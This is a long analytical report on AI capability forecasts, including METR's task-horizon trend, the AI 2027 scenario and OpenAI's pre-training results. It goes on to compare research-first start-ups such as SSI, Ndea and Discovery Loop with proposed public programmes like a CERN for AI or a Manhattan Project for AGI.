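The growth rate is more certain than the individual results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those human times could shift the task horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every four months, that would move a forecast by about five months, which matters little when the forecast is measured in years. The reanalysis could not rule out the more serious possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled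 people, which would make the doubling time itself wrong.

The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* suggested in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would slow that year or the next, because companies had been moving compute into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a small base and could not keep that up once it took a sizeable share of the total. The slowdown had not appeared by 20 November, when METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

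In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training results using another measure, log-perplexity. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that came next in a text it had not seen. A lower figure means better prediction. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

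These results don't fully support either side's account. Gary Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that scaling was an empirical trend, like Moore's Law, and had begun to fade. He was largely right about OpenAI's pre-training up to that point, though GPT-4.5, a larger model, improved on GPT-4. But the laboratories kept improving their models with a different method, and then pre-training recovered. Evidently, a frontier laboratory can at least sometimes find a new approach when an old one stalls, without waiting decades. The comparison is imperfect because models divide text into pieces differently and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that these limits produced the shape of the graph.

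### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems nearly automate programming by early 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. The date came from Kokotajlo's own estimate rather than a model. It was roughly his median when the team began writing in early 2024, Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. His median had moved later by publication, but the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

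The scenario soon looked too fast. It had models solving 85% of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, by the end of August 2025, but commenters in the LessWrong thread noted that the best score was about 75%. It also projected that by the end of the year models would complete tasks that take people four hours, with 80% success. GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks at that success rate, and one commenter doubted that any model that year would do eight times as well. By the following spring the best result had passed three hours, some months behind the scenario. The scenario's projected curve kept getting steeper, though, and reached tasks that take people months by November 2026.

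The scenario may have underestimated the speed of research. It forecast that AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a pace roughly twice the earlier one, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Kokotajlo then returned to his original date, writing that the intelligence explosion would come "in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

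Other forecasters have also missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that task horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They reached just over two, and he judged progress to have been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30%, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra called her 14 January 2026 predictions about software engineering much too conservative a few weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The Forecasting Research Institute also judged its expert panel's benchmark forecasts too conservative.

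Amodei's forecast for software developers falls due in January 2027. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, twice the share in March. That is rapid progress, but if OpenAI's experience is typical, Amodei's forecast, taken literally, will be wrong. These cases show that forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than progress on finished work.

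### The objection about open-ended work

Critics accept most of these measurements but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and most benchmarks consist of the same kind of task. But when researchers choose a research direction, nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, both of which OpenAI deliberately trains for. One or two more successes on those tasks could raise a model's task horizon considerably. Naam's comparison with records from inside OpenAI and Google also found much shorter task lengths in real work.

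METR's November results support the critics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The laboratories' best reply is that they still employ people, who can supply the judgement while AI systems do more of the checkable work. According to the Russian report on OpenAI's figures, specialists at OpenAI told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. Progress on the capabilities index still did not slow. This reply works as long as a laboratory's own researchers can find the missing ideas. But the March 2028 target seems to require that AI systems soon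 find such ideas themselves, and the reply does not show that they will.

Nobody has measured the models' judgement for long enough to predict whether it will improve as their programming did. One of OpenAI's pre-training specialists said he was still better than the models at seeing which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

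## The case for small research-first companies

OpenAI's own specialists say that most of the key ideas behind its latest models still came from people. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, thinks the large laboratories are badly placed to find the next key ideas. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which does research and sells nothing. Dozens of similar companies have appeared since. Most of their founders believe that current methods lack something important, and that a small group can find it sooner than a laboratory with products to sell.

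### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From 2012 to about 2020, he said, researchers tried many different things on fairly small computers. After GPT-3, the industry came to believe that more compute and data would reliably produce a better model. Companies liked this approach because they knew roughly what they would get from buying more chips, whereas paying researchers to look for a new idea might produce nothing.

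As a result, every company did the same thing, and Sutskever thinks there are now considerably more companies than ideas. The supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models. He therefore expects progress to depend on new ideas again, as it did before 2020, but with much larger computers.

Sutskever is looking for an idea about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He describes a model that fixes a programming bug by introducing a second one and, when the user complains, fixes the second by bringing back the first. The same model may do very well in programming contests. Sutskever compares it to a student who has practised for contests for 10,000 hours, and says that another student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would probably have the better career. Companies train their models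 like the first student, on every contest problem they can find and many more that they generate. He suspects that researchers also pick training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, often without meaning to, and that this makes scores rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever accepts that people may learn to see and move quickly because evolution has built so much knowledge into the brain. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could presumably use too. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much hardware the method needs, and Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. He has opinions about what the method is but would not discuss them, because companies no longer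 share such ideas freely.

His goal is a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all. He imagines something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. He expected this in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. The early end matches what Hassabis said in May 2026, and the late end is Erdil's median for the automation of remote work.

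Sutskever also predicted that the existing approach would earn enormous revenue but "peter out" before reaching this goal. It showed little sign of petering out in the following year, when task horizons kept growing and OpenAI's pre-training began to improve again. But those measurements don't refute him, because they mostly cover fixed tasks, and a model could do well on all of them and still be poor at learning a new job.

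### How much compute a new idea needs

A small company can compete in this way only if it can test ideas cheaply. Sutskever argues from history that it can. He helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, which used two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train neural networks. The transformer experiments of 2017 used between 8 and 64 GPUs, and Sutskever reckons that 64 of that year's chips equal about two of today's. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, reports training its larger model for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours. If a current chip is 32 times as fast, as Sutskever's comparison implies, one chip could now repeat that run in 21 hours.

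These examples are biased because everyone already knows that the ideas worked. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 promising ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would fail on a larger model. Sutskever's examples show that an idea can need little compute, but they don't show that a small company is the best place to come up with one. The transformer came from Google, and the reasoning model o1, which he also cited as an advance that needed fairly little compute, came from OpenAI.

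Sutskever then argued that SSI's research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked. SSI had raised $3 billion by then. The large laboratories had raised far more, but he subtracted what they spend on compute for customers, engineers and salespeople for their products, and researchers working on product features. The laboratories divide the rest among many projects, while SSI can spend everything on one line of research.

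Patel replied that OpenAI spent an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments, though he did not say whose estimate this was. That figure already excludes the cost of serving customers, which was Sutskever's largest deduction, and Sutskever answered only that OpenAI had to split the money among more kinds of work. If SSI spent all of its $3 billion on experiments over five years, Sutskever's shortest estimate of the time needed, it would have $600 million a year. OpenAI would have to divide $5.5 billion equally among about nine projects for SSI to match its spending on any one of them. OpenAI may well have had nine projects, but it could also move most of its budget to whichever one began to work.

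Sutskever said in that interview that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. Eight months later, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to a new generation of chips, increasing its compute by an order of magnitude. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that SSI expected to reach that level within 12 months. NVIDIA did not disclose the sum, but Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, reported that a source told Reuters it was $5 billion.

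Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* quotes Sutskever's explanation that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". We would expect this if both men were right. A few people with modest compute may find an idea, but they need far more compute to learn how good it is, and still more to build the best system with it.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the idea because SSI has published nothing about it. Verdict reports that NVIDIA invested after unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research. This is some evidence that the work impressed knowledgeable people, although NVIDIA also sells chips and so has a commercial interest. Sutskever says a researcher needs a strong belief about how things must work in order to persist when an experiment fails, because the cause may only be a bug. That attitude has served him well, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice.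 SSI's secrecy is a weakness because outsiders cannot point out any mistakes, which was LeCun's complaint about closed laboratories.

### Other bets

LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to work on his world models.

Flapping Airplanes wants to train and run models with much less data and compute. Its founder, Ben Spector, was a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford when he approached investors in the autumn of 2025. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that he had a new idea for training models but no idea for a product. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that he raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion by October. A method that needed less data would be valuable even if it never led to AGI, because the large laboratories would pay for it. This gives Flapping Airplanes more ways to succeed as a business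 than SSI has.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea in January 2025. Chollet, a former Google engineer, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can learn a new task from a few examples. Ndea works on program synthesis, in which a system looks for a short program that reproduces a few examples of a task and then runs that program on new cases. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 instructions to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. Ndea plans to have a neural network suggest which instructions to try. If the network could narrow the choice to three at each step, only about 59,000 programs would remain, and a computer could check them quickly. It is still an open question whether a network can make such good suggestions for unfamiliar problems, and this is close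 to the problem of generalisation that Sutskever wants to solve.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, makes the most extreme case for small companies. He founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million from investors, a tiny sum by the standards of these companies. He thinks the decisive code for AGI will be tens of thousands of lines long, compared with millions for a web browser, so one person could conceivably write it. He also thinks a handful of simple insights are missing and that very few people are in a position to combine them.

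Carmack is probably right about the length of the program, since a basic transformer takes only a few hundred lines. But a short program can still take a lot of effort to find. Frontier laboratories also spend much of their effort on preparing data, running experiments and keeping thousands of chips working together, and a short central program would not remove that work. In 2025, Carmack showed a robot that learned to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. DeepMind had taught a program to play such games in 2013, but in a simulator that paused while the program chose each move. Carmack's robot deals with delays and imperfect controls, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

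These companies are less independent of one another than you might expect from their number. SSI, Flapping Airplanes and Ndea all want to build systems that learn more from fewer examples, though their methods may differ. Oren Etzioni, in *The Virgin Unicorns*, looked at twelve highly valued companies of this kind and found that nearly all the founders came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. NVIDIA had invested in nine of the twelve. People who trained together are likely to share some assumptions, although many of the founders left their employers because they wanted to try something else.

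### Discovery Loop

Sutskever thinks ideas are scarce, whereas Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, wants to make it much faster to try them. Dean founded Discovery Loop with three long-standing colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, and with Google as a founding investor, according to Hindustan Times' *Google’s 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years*. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the company plans to automate the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. It will begin with machine-learning research and use the system on its own work before offering it to others.

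In early December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet and, as individuals, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun. He reported that the company had a team of 43 people and more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also reported that productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere.

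Dean did not explain how he measured productivity or how many of the 5,000 loops produced a change worth keeping. Agents can run thousands of small trials without finding anything important, so the count is evidence that the system operates but not that research has become faster. The company has shared early results with a few other companies but has not announced a product or release date.

In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind AI 2027, expects Dean's company, Discovery Loop, to use other companies' frontier models more than it builds its own. If so, Discovery Loop would depend on models from Google or from its direct competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research.

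### Money and results so far

Akshita Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 of these companies founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had a commercial offering, or ten companies at most. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. SSI alone raised $8 billion. If the total includes all of that, the other 28 raised an average of just over $500 million each.

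Totals vary with the definition. Rosenberg and Kotite's *The Rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at over $40 billion since 2024. Both are partners at Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding round and so has an interest in the category looking large.

FutureSearch forecast when six of the companies would first have a frontier model. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index or, for a company that releases nothing, if independent experts judged it to be of a similar standard. The table also includes Flapping Airplanes, which FutureSearch did not forecast.

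| Company | Founder | Main bet | Money raised | Released so far | Median date for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever | Models that generalise as well as people | About $8 billion | Nothing | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | Strong models that anyone can download | About $4.6 billion | One model, Beam 1.0 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | Models that customers can adapt | Over $2 billion | Tinker, a tool for adapting models, and one model, Inkling | January 2032 |
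| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion | No product | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and colleagues | Automated experiments | $1.2 billion | No product | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | About $1 billion | No product | June 2039 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector | Training with less data and compute | About $1.2 billion | No product | No forecast |

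The two companies that have released models are well behind the frontier. Beam 1.0 scored 30 on an index of general ability in October 2026, when the fifth-best model scored 54. Inkling ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models when it was released. But both companies use methods fairly similar to those of the large laboratories, so their scores are weak evidence about whether a new idea would work.

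FutureSearch's dates are very uncertain, ranging from November 2027 to July 2039 for SSI. They are also less informative for some companies than for others, since AMI Labs could make great progress in predicting video without appearing on any index of language models. The difference in resources is easier to establish. FutureSearch expects the best-equipped of the six companies to have about 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards 10 gigawatts.

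FutureSearch concludes from this that anyone who invests in these companies must believe that language models will stall and that recursive self-improvement won't happen, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would reach AGI first. That conclusion is too strong, because an investor can accept poor odds if the potential return is large enough, and Dean's company is itself a bet on automated research. But it does apply to Sutskever's timetable. If the laboratories automate research by 2028, as OpenAI intends, a company that needs until the 2030s to find its idea will probably be too late.

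A small company could still hasten AGI even if another company builds it first. Sutskever expects that when one company shows a system that learns like a person, its competitors will know that it is possible and try to work out how it works. He thinks they would eventually catch up, as they have with earlier advances.

### DeepMind and OpenAI as precedents

According to Mint, investors in these companies are looking for the next OpenAI, which began as a research laboratory. DeepMind also began as one, founded in London in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hardly anyone then would fund a company that said it wanted to build AGI, and the founders planned for about twenty years of work. They had no product and used games to test their systems. In December 2013 they published work on a program that learned to play several Atari games from the screen image, and the next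 month Google bought the company for a reported £400 million.

The sale to Google gave DeepMind a rich parent company and plenty of compute. Some of its work went into Google's services, but for nine years it could devote most of its effort to research such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined group built Google's Gemini models.

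OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders gave no date for AGI and said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They wanted to do research without needing to make money. Donors pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

OpenAI changed course once its leaders decided that progress depended on scale. In 2019 they said they would need billions of dollars, mainly for compute and staff. That year they created a company whose investors could earn a limited return, and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost seven years after OpenAI launched.

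DeepMind and OpenAI show that a research-first start-up can reach the frontier, but OpenAI did so largely by scaling up Google's idea, the transformer. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, followed a similar path, and by late 2025 it expected to reach annual revenue of about $9 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that a small group can recognise another company's good idea and pursue it harder than that company does, but weaker evidence that a small group can invent one. DeepMind's early work on games is a better precedent for what Sutskever is attempting.

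Companies that failed are easy to forget. Vicarious, a Californian start-up, also began in 2010 and also aimed at human-like intelligence. It raised money from Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, but in 2022 it sold most of its business to an Alphabet robotics company for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in.

DeepMind and OpenAI each turned to a much larger company for money and compute within four years of starting. SSI did so after two years. It originally planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that competing for customers wouldn't distract its researchers. Asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". He might release something earlier if the research took a long time, or because he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. If his longest estimate of 20 years is right,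 even $8 billion would provide only $400 million a year.

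## The case for a large public research programme

Sutskever's investors may have to wait until 2045, by his longest estimate. Advocates of a public programme think governments could wait more easily, but disagree about how to organise the work. Some want an open institution that belongs to many countries, like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Others want one country to direct a national effort, like the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs.

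### What public money can pay for

Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems, and that companies had the money but preferred narrow problems with an early payoff. He wanted thousands of scientists from many countries to work together on teaching machines to read, and he wanted the results to be a public good.

Investors have become more patient. SSI raised $8 billion without a product, so long and risky research can now attract private money, at least when the founder is famous. But private investors seldom fund knowledge that everyone can use. A company that spends $100 million to learn that a promising method fails has a strong incentive to keep the result secret, even if its rivals then repeat the mistake. A public laboratory could publish the result so that other teams could try something else.

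Public money has also kept unfashionable ideas alive. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) argue that American federal funds supported alternatives to the dominant approach in AI long before anyone could tell which would succeed. They list six candidates for the next dominant approach, including robots that learn from the physical world and chips that imitate nerve tissue. Most of these researchers are academics who would benefit from such funding, but the history of deep learning supports their argument. In 2004, when most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began to support a small group that still worked on them, led by Geoffrey Hinton and including LeCun and Bengio.

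That programme cost very little, so it is better evidence for long-term grants than for a vast new institution. The case for a large programme depends on the next stage, when researchers need thousands of chips to test whether an idea still works in a big model. LeCun's imagined doctoral student could then apply to a public laboratory for compute.

### A CERN for AI

The most detailed design comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI". They don't promise AGI by any date, but they want the institution to eventually be able to advance the world's most capable systems.

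Petropoulos and colleagues take the research structure from ARPA, the American defence agency now called DARPA. Each programme would have a director who spends three months defending a plan before independent experts. If the plan survives, the director gets five to seven years and wide freedom to give grants to universities and companies. A second set of programmes would employ permanent in-house teams for work that needs close collaboration, such as training large models, or that has military uses. At least a quarter of the institution's compute and staff spending would go to fundamental research. They would accept a success rate of about 10%, because they expect the few successes to make up for the failures.

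Member countries would control the institution through a board of political representatives, whose votes could depend partly on how much each country paid. The board would appoint the executive director and decide major questions by supermajority, but would stay out of daily management. Two boards of independent experts would advise it and carry out audits, and companies would have only an advisory role. The first members would be countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

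In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The money would come mainly from the EU, national governments and private partners, with some later income from licences and from renting out spare compute. They call long-term commitments essential because the programmes would outlast the first budget and AI chips last only about four years.

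The design resembles CERN less than its name suggests. CERN builds a few enormous machines, which thousands of outside scientists share, because physicists largely agree on what they need to measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is a data centre, which can run many experiments but doesn't help researchers decide which ones to run. The institution would publish its models at first, license more dangerous ones to selected companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. Sharing is the best argument for funding it publicly, but it would share least when its models were closest to AGI.

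Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, cares more about safety than about Europe's position. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a version of the public research programme meant to make AI secure, safe and in the global interest, but he isn't sure it is the right overall plan.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is more demanding than those most forecasters use.

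Private companies would do most of the work. A comment on the LessWrong post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes the commission's request for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. Such contracts could let a company build a data centre without worrying about next year's budget vote. eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* reports that the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a project with this rating could get chips or transformers first.

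The US government commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-style AI programme left out most of what a research plan needs. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that it stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies. The commission did not propose a budget or a scientific head, or explain how the programme would choose between competing methods. In the original Manhattan Project, the Army owned the factories and General Leslie Groves could make such choices himself.

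### What governments had started by late 2026

The closest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Its main purpose is to use AI in science, although officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Darío Gil, who runs it, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity of the $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. His department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. In October it gave $159 million to twelve larger projects, on subjects such as fusion, rare-earth elements and particle accelerators (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists them). All twelve could succeed without bringing AGI much closer.

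Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis. Some 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, much of it in compute and access to models. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of annual US output, equivalent to about $120 billion a year today. Gil told FedScoop that funding limited what he could do. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

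Europe has come closer to Marcus's idea on a small scale. On 2 December 2026, seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). A public consortium will own a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers and chooses its own projects. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that it will work on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, which are too expensive for a university team and too far from commercial use for many investors. The founders want open science but have not yet decided how to license the results. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

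EFAI's founders value the resources for its first phase at over €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that in early 2025 companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000 top chips.

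The European Commission has supported EFAI alongside projects of its own. One is a plan for large shared computing centres, covered in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Another, RAISE, collects pledges from companies such as NVIDIA and Google DeepMind to provide scientists with models, data and compute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN, which would be a single pan-European research centre. The objection is fair, because computing centres and donated software help existing research groups but don't bring a large scientific staff together around one problem.

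### Four earlier programmes

Governments have tried large directed programmes before. They differed in how much of the science people already knew when they began.

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Goal | Result | Was the science known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942–1946 | About $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | First test in July 1945 | Mostly |
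| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | More than ¥50 billion, about $400 million | Computers that reason and converse | Working parallel machines that few people wanted | No |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (DARPA) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military vehicles, pilots and commanders | Better components, but no general machine intelligence | No |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–2023 | €607 million, about half of the original plan | A computer simulation of the human brain | Brain atlases and shared research tools, but no full simulation | No |

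The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, but physicists had answered the central question of whether a bomb was feasible before it began. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Earlier estimates had been in tonnes. The main remaining problem was to produce enough material. Nobody knew the best way, so the Army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium.

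Los Alamos still had serious surprises. In 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the bomb they had planned, and the laboratory reorganised within weeks around a different design. But the scientists knew exactly what a bomb had to do and could check their designs against established physics. AI has no equivalent of Frisch and Peierls's calculation. Companies can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but nobody knows how good that prediction must be to produce AGI.

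Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project with a schedule and a method. The method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The ministry had electronics companies design special machines for it. The machines worked, but nobody knew how to write down enough knowledge for a computer to converse sensibly, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy special ones.

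DARPA made a similar mistake with a wider range of methods. It planned a self-driving Army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders, and set dates for each. Each application depended on advances in vision, speech or reasoning, and those depended on faster computers, so a delay in one part held up the others. The initiative did produce useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition. It also helped pay for the research vans at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 a small neural network learned to steer. That approach was not on the schedule, but it had a better future than most of the methods in the original plan. Disappointment with both projects contributed to an AI winter, a sharp fall in funding.

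The Human Brain Project failed for a related reason. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind it, hoped to simulate a whole human brain within a decade, but his colleagues disagreed about how much biological detail the simulation needed, and many thought the attempt premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed a letter of protest. The project changed its management the next year and increasingly focused on tools that many laboratories could use, which became its most useful legacy. During the same ten years, companies built AlphaGo and ChatGPT from artificial neurons far simpler than those Markram wanted to simulate.

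The three disappointing programmes also had much less money than the Manhattan Project, but this probably does not explain the difference in results, at least for the two from the 1980s. Neural networks later needed computers many thousands of times faster, as well as the text and pictures of the internet, and no government could have bought either in 1985.

A Manhattan Project for AGI therefore makes most sense if the heads of the frontier laboratories are right that the method is already known. But in that case companies are already pursuing it with their own money, and the government could give them priority for chips and electricity but contribute few ideas. If LeCun and Marcus are right that the method is not yet known, Congress would be setting a deadline for discoveries, as Japan did.

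### Speed, choice of method and money

Critics of public programmes usually complain first that governments are slow. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed a CERN-like institution in 2024, and EFAI will open almost three years later at the earliest. Hiring is also difficult. Petropoulos and colleagues cite auditors who found that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, added only 21 people in 2023, bringing its total to 36.

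They reply that most of this is avoidable, and propose a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership between public bodies and companies. EuroHPC, which has this form, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation like CERN takes years to set up. EuroHPC also chose its own restrictive hiring rules, so a new body could pay more competitive salaries. This is a good answer on setup and hiring, but it is less convincing on large decisions, because a board of national politicians would still have to approve major releases by supermajority.

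Officials may also commit to a single approach, as Japan's did. Programme directors with separate budgets would reduce that risk, since each could back a different idea. Petropoulos and colleagues also warn that countries might favour projects that help their own industries. Grants chosen to satisfy each member country could look diverse while paying for much the same research in several places. Still, private companies already concentrate on language models, so a public programme that deliberately funded other methods would add more variety than another commercial laboratory would.

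The objection about money is the hardest to answer. The think tank's proposed budget comes to €10–12 billion a year. It includes €25 billion for data centres, which would provide about €6 billion worth of compute a year over the chips' four-year life. That is close to the $5–6 billion a year that OpenAI was spending on experiments, according to an estimate Dwarkesh Patel quoted in 2025. By this measure, the full proposal would have given Europe a research laboratory comparable to OpenAI at that time.

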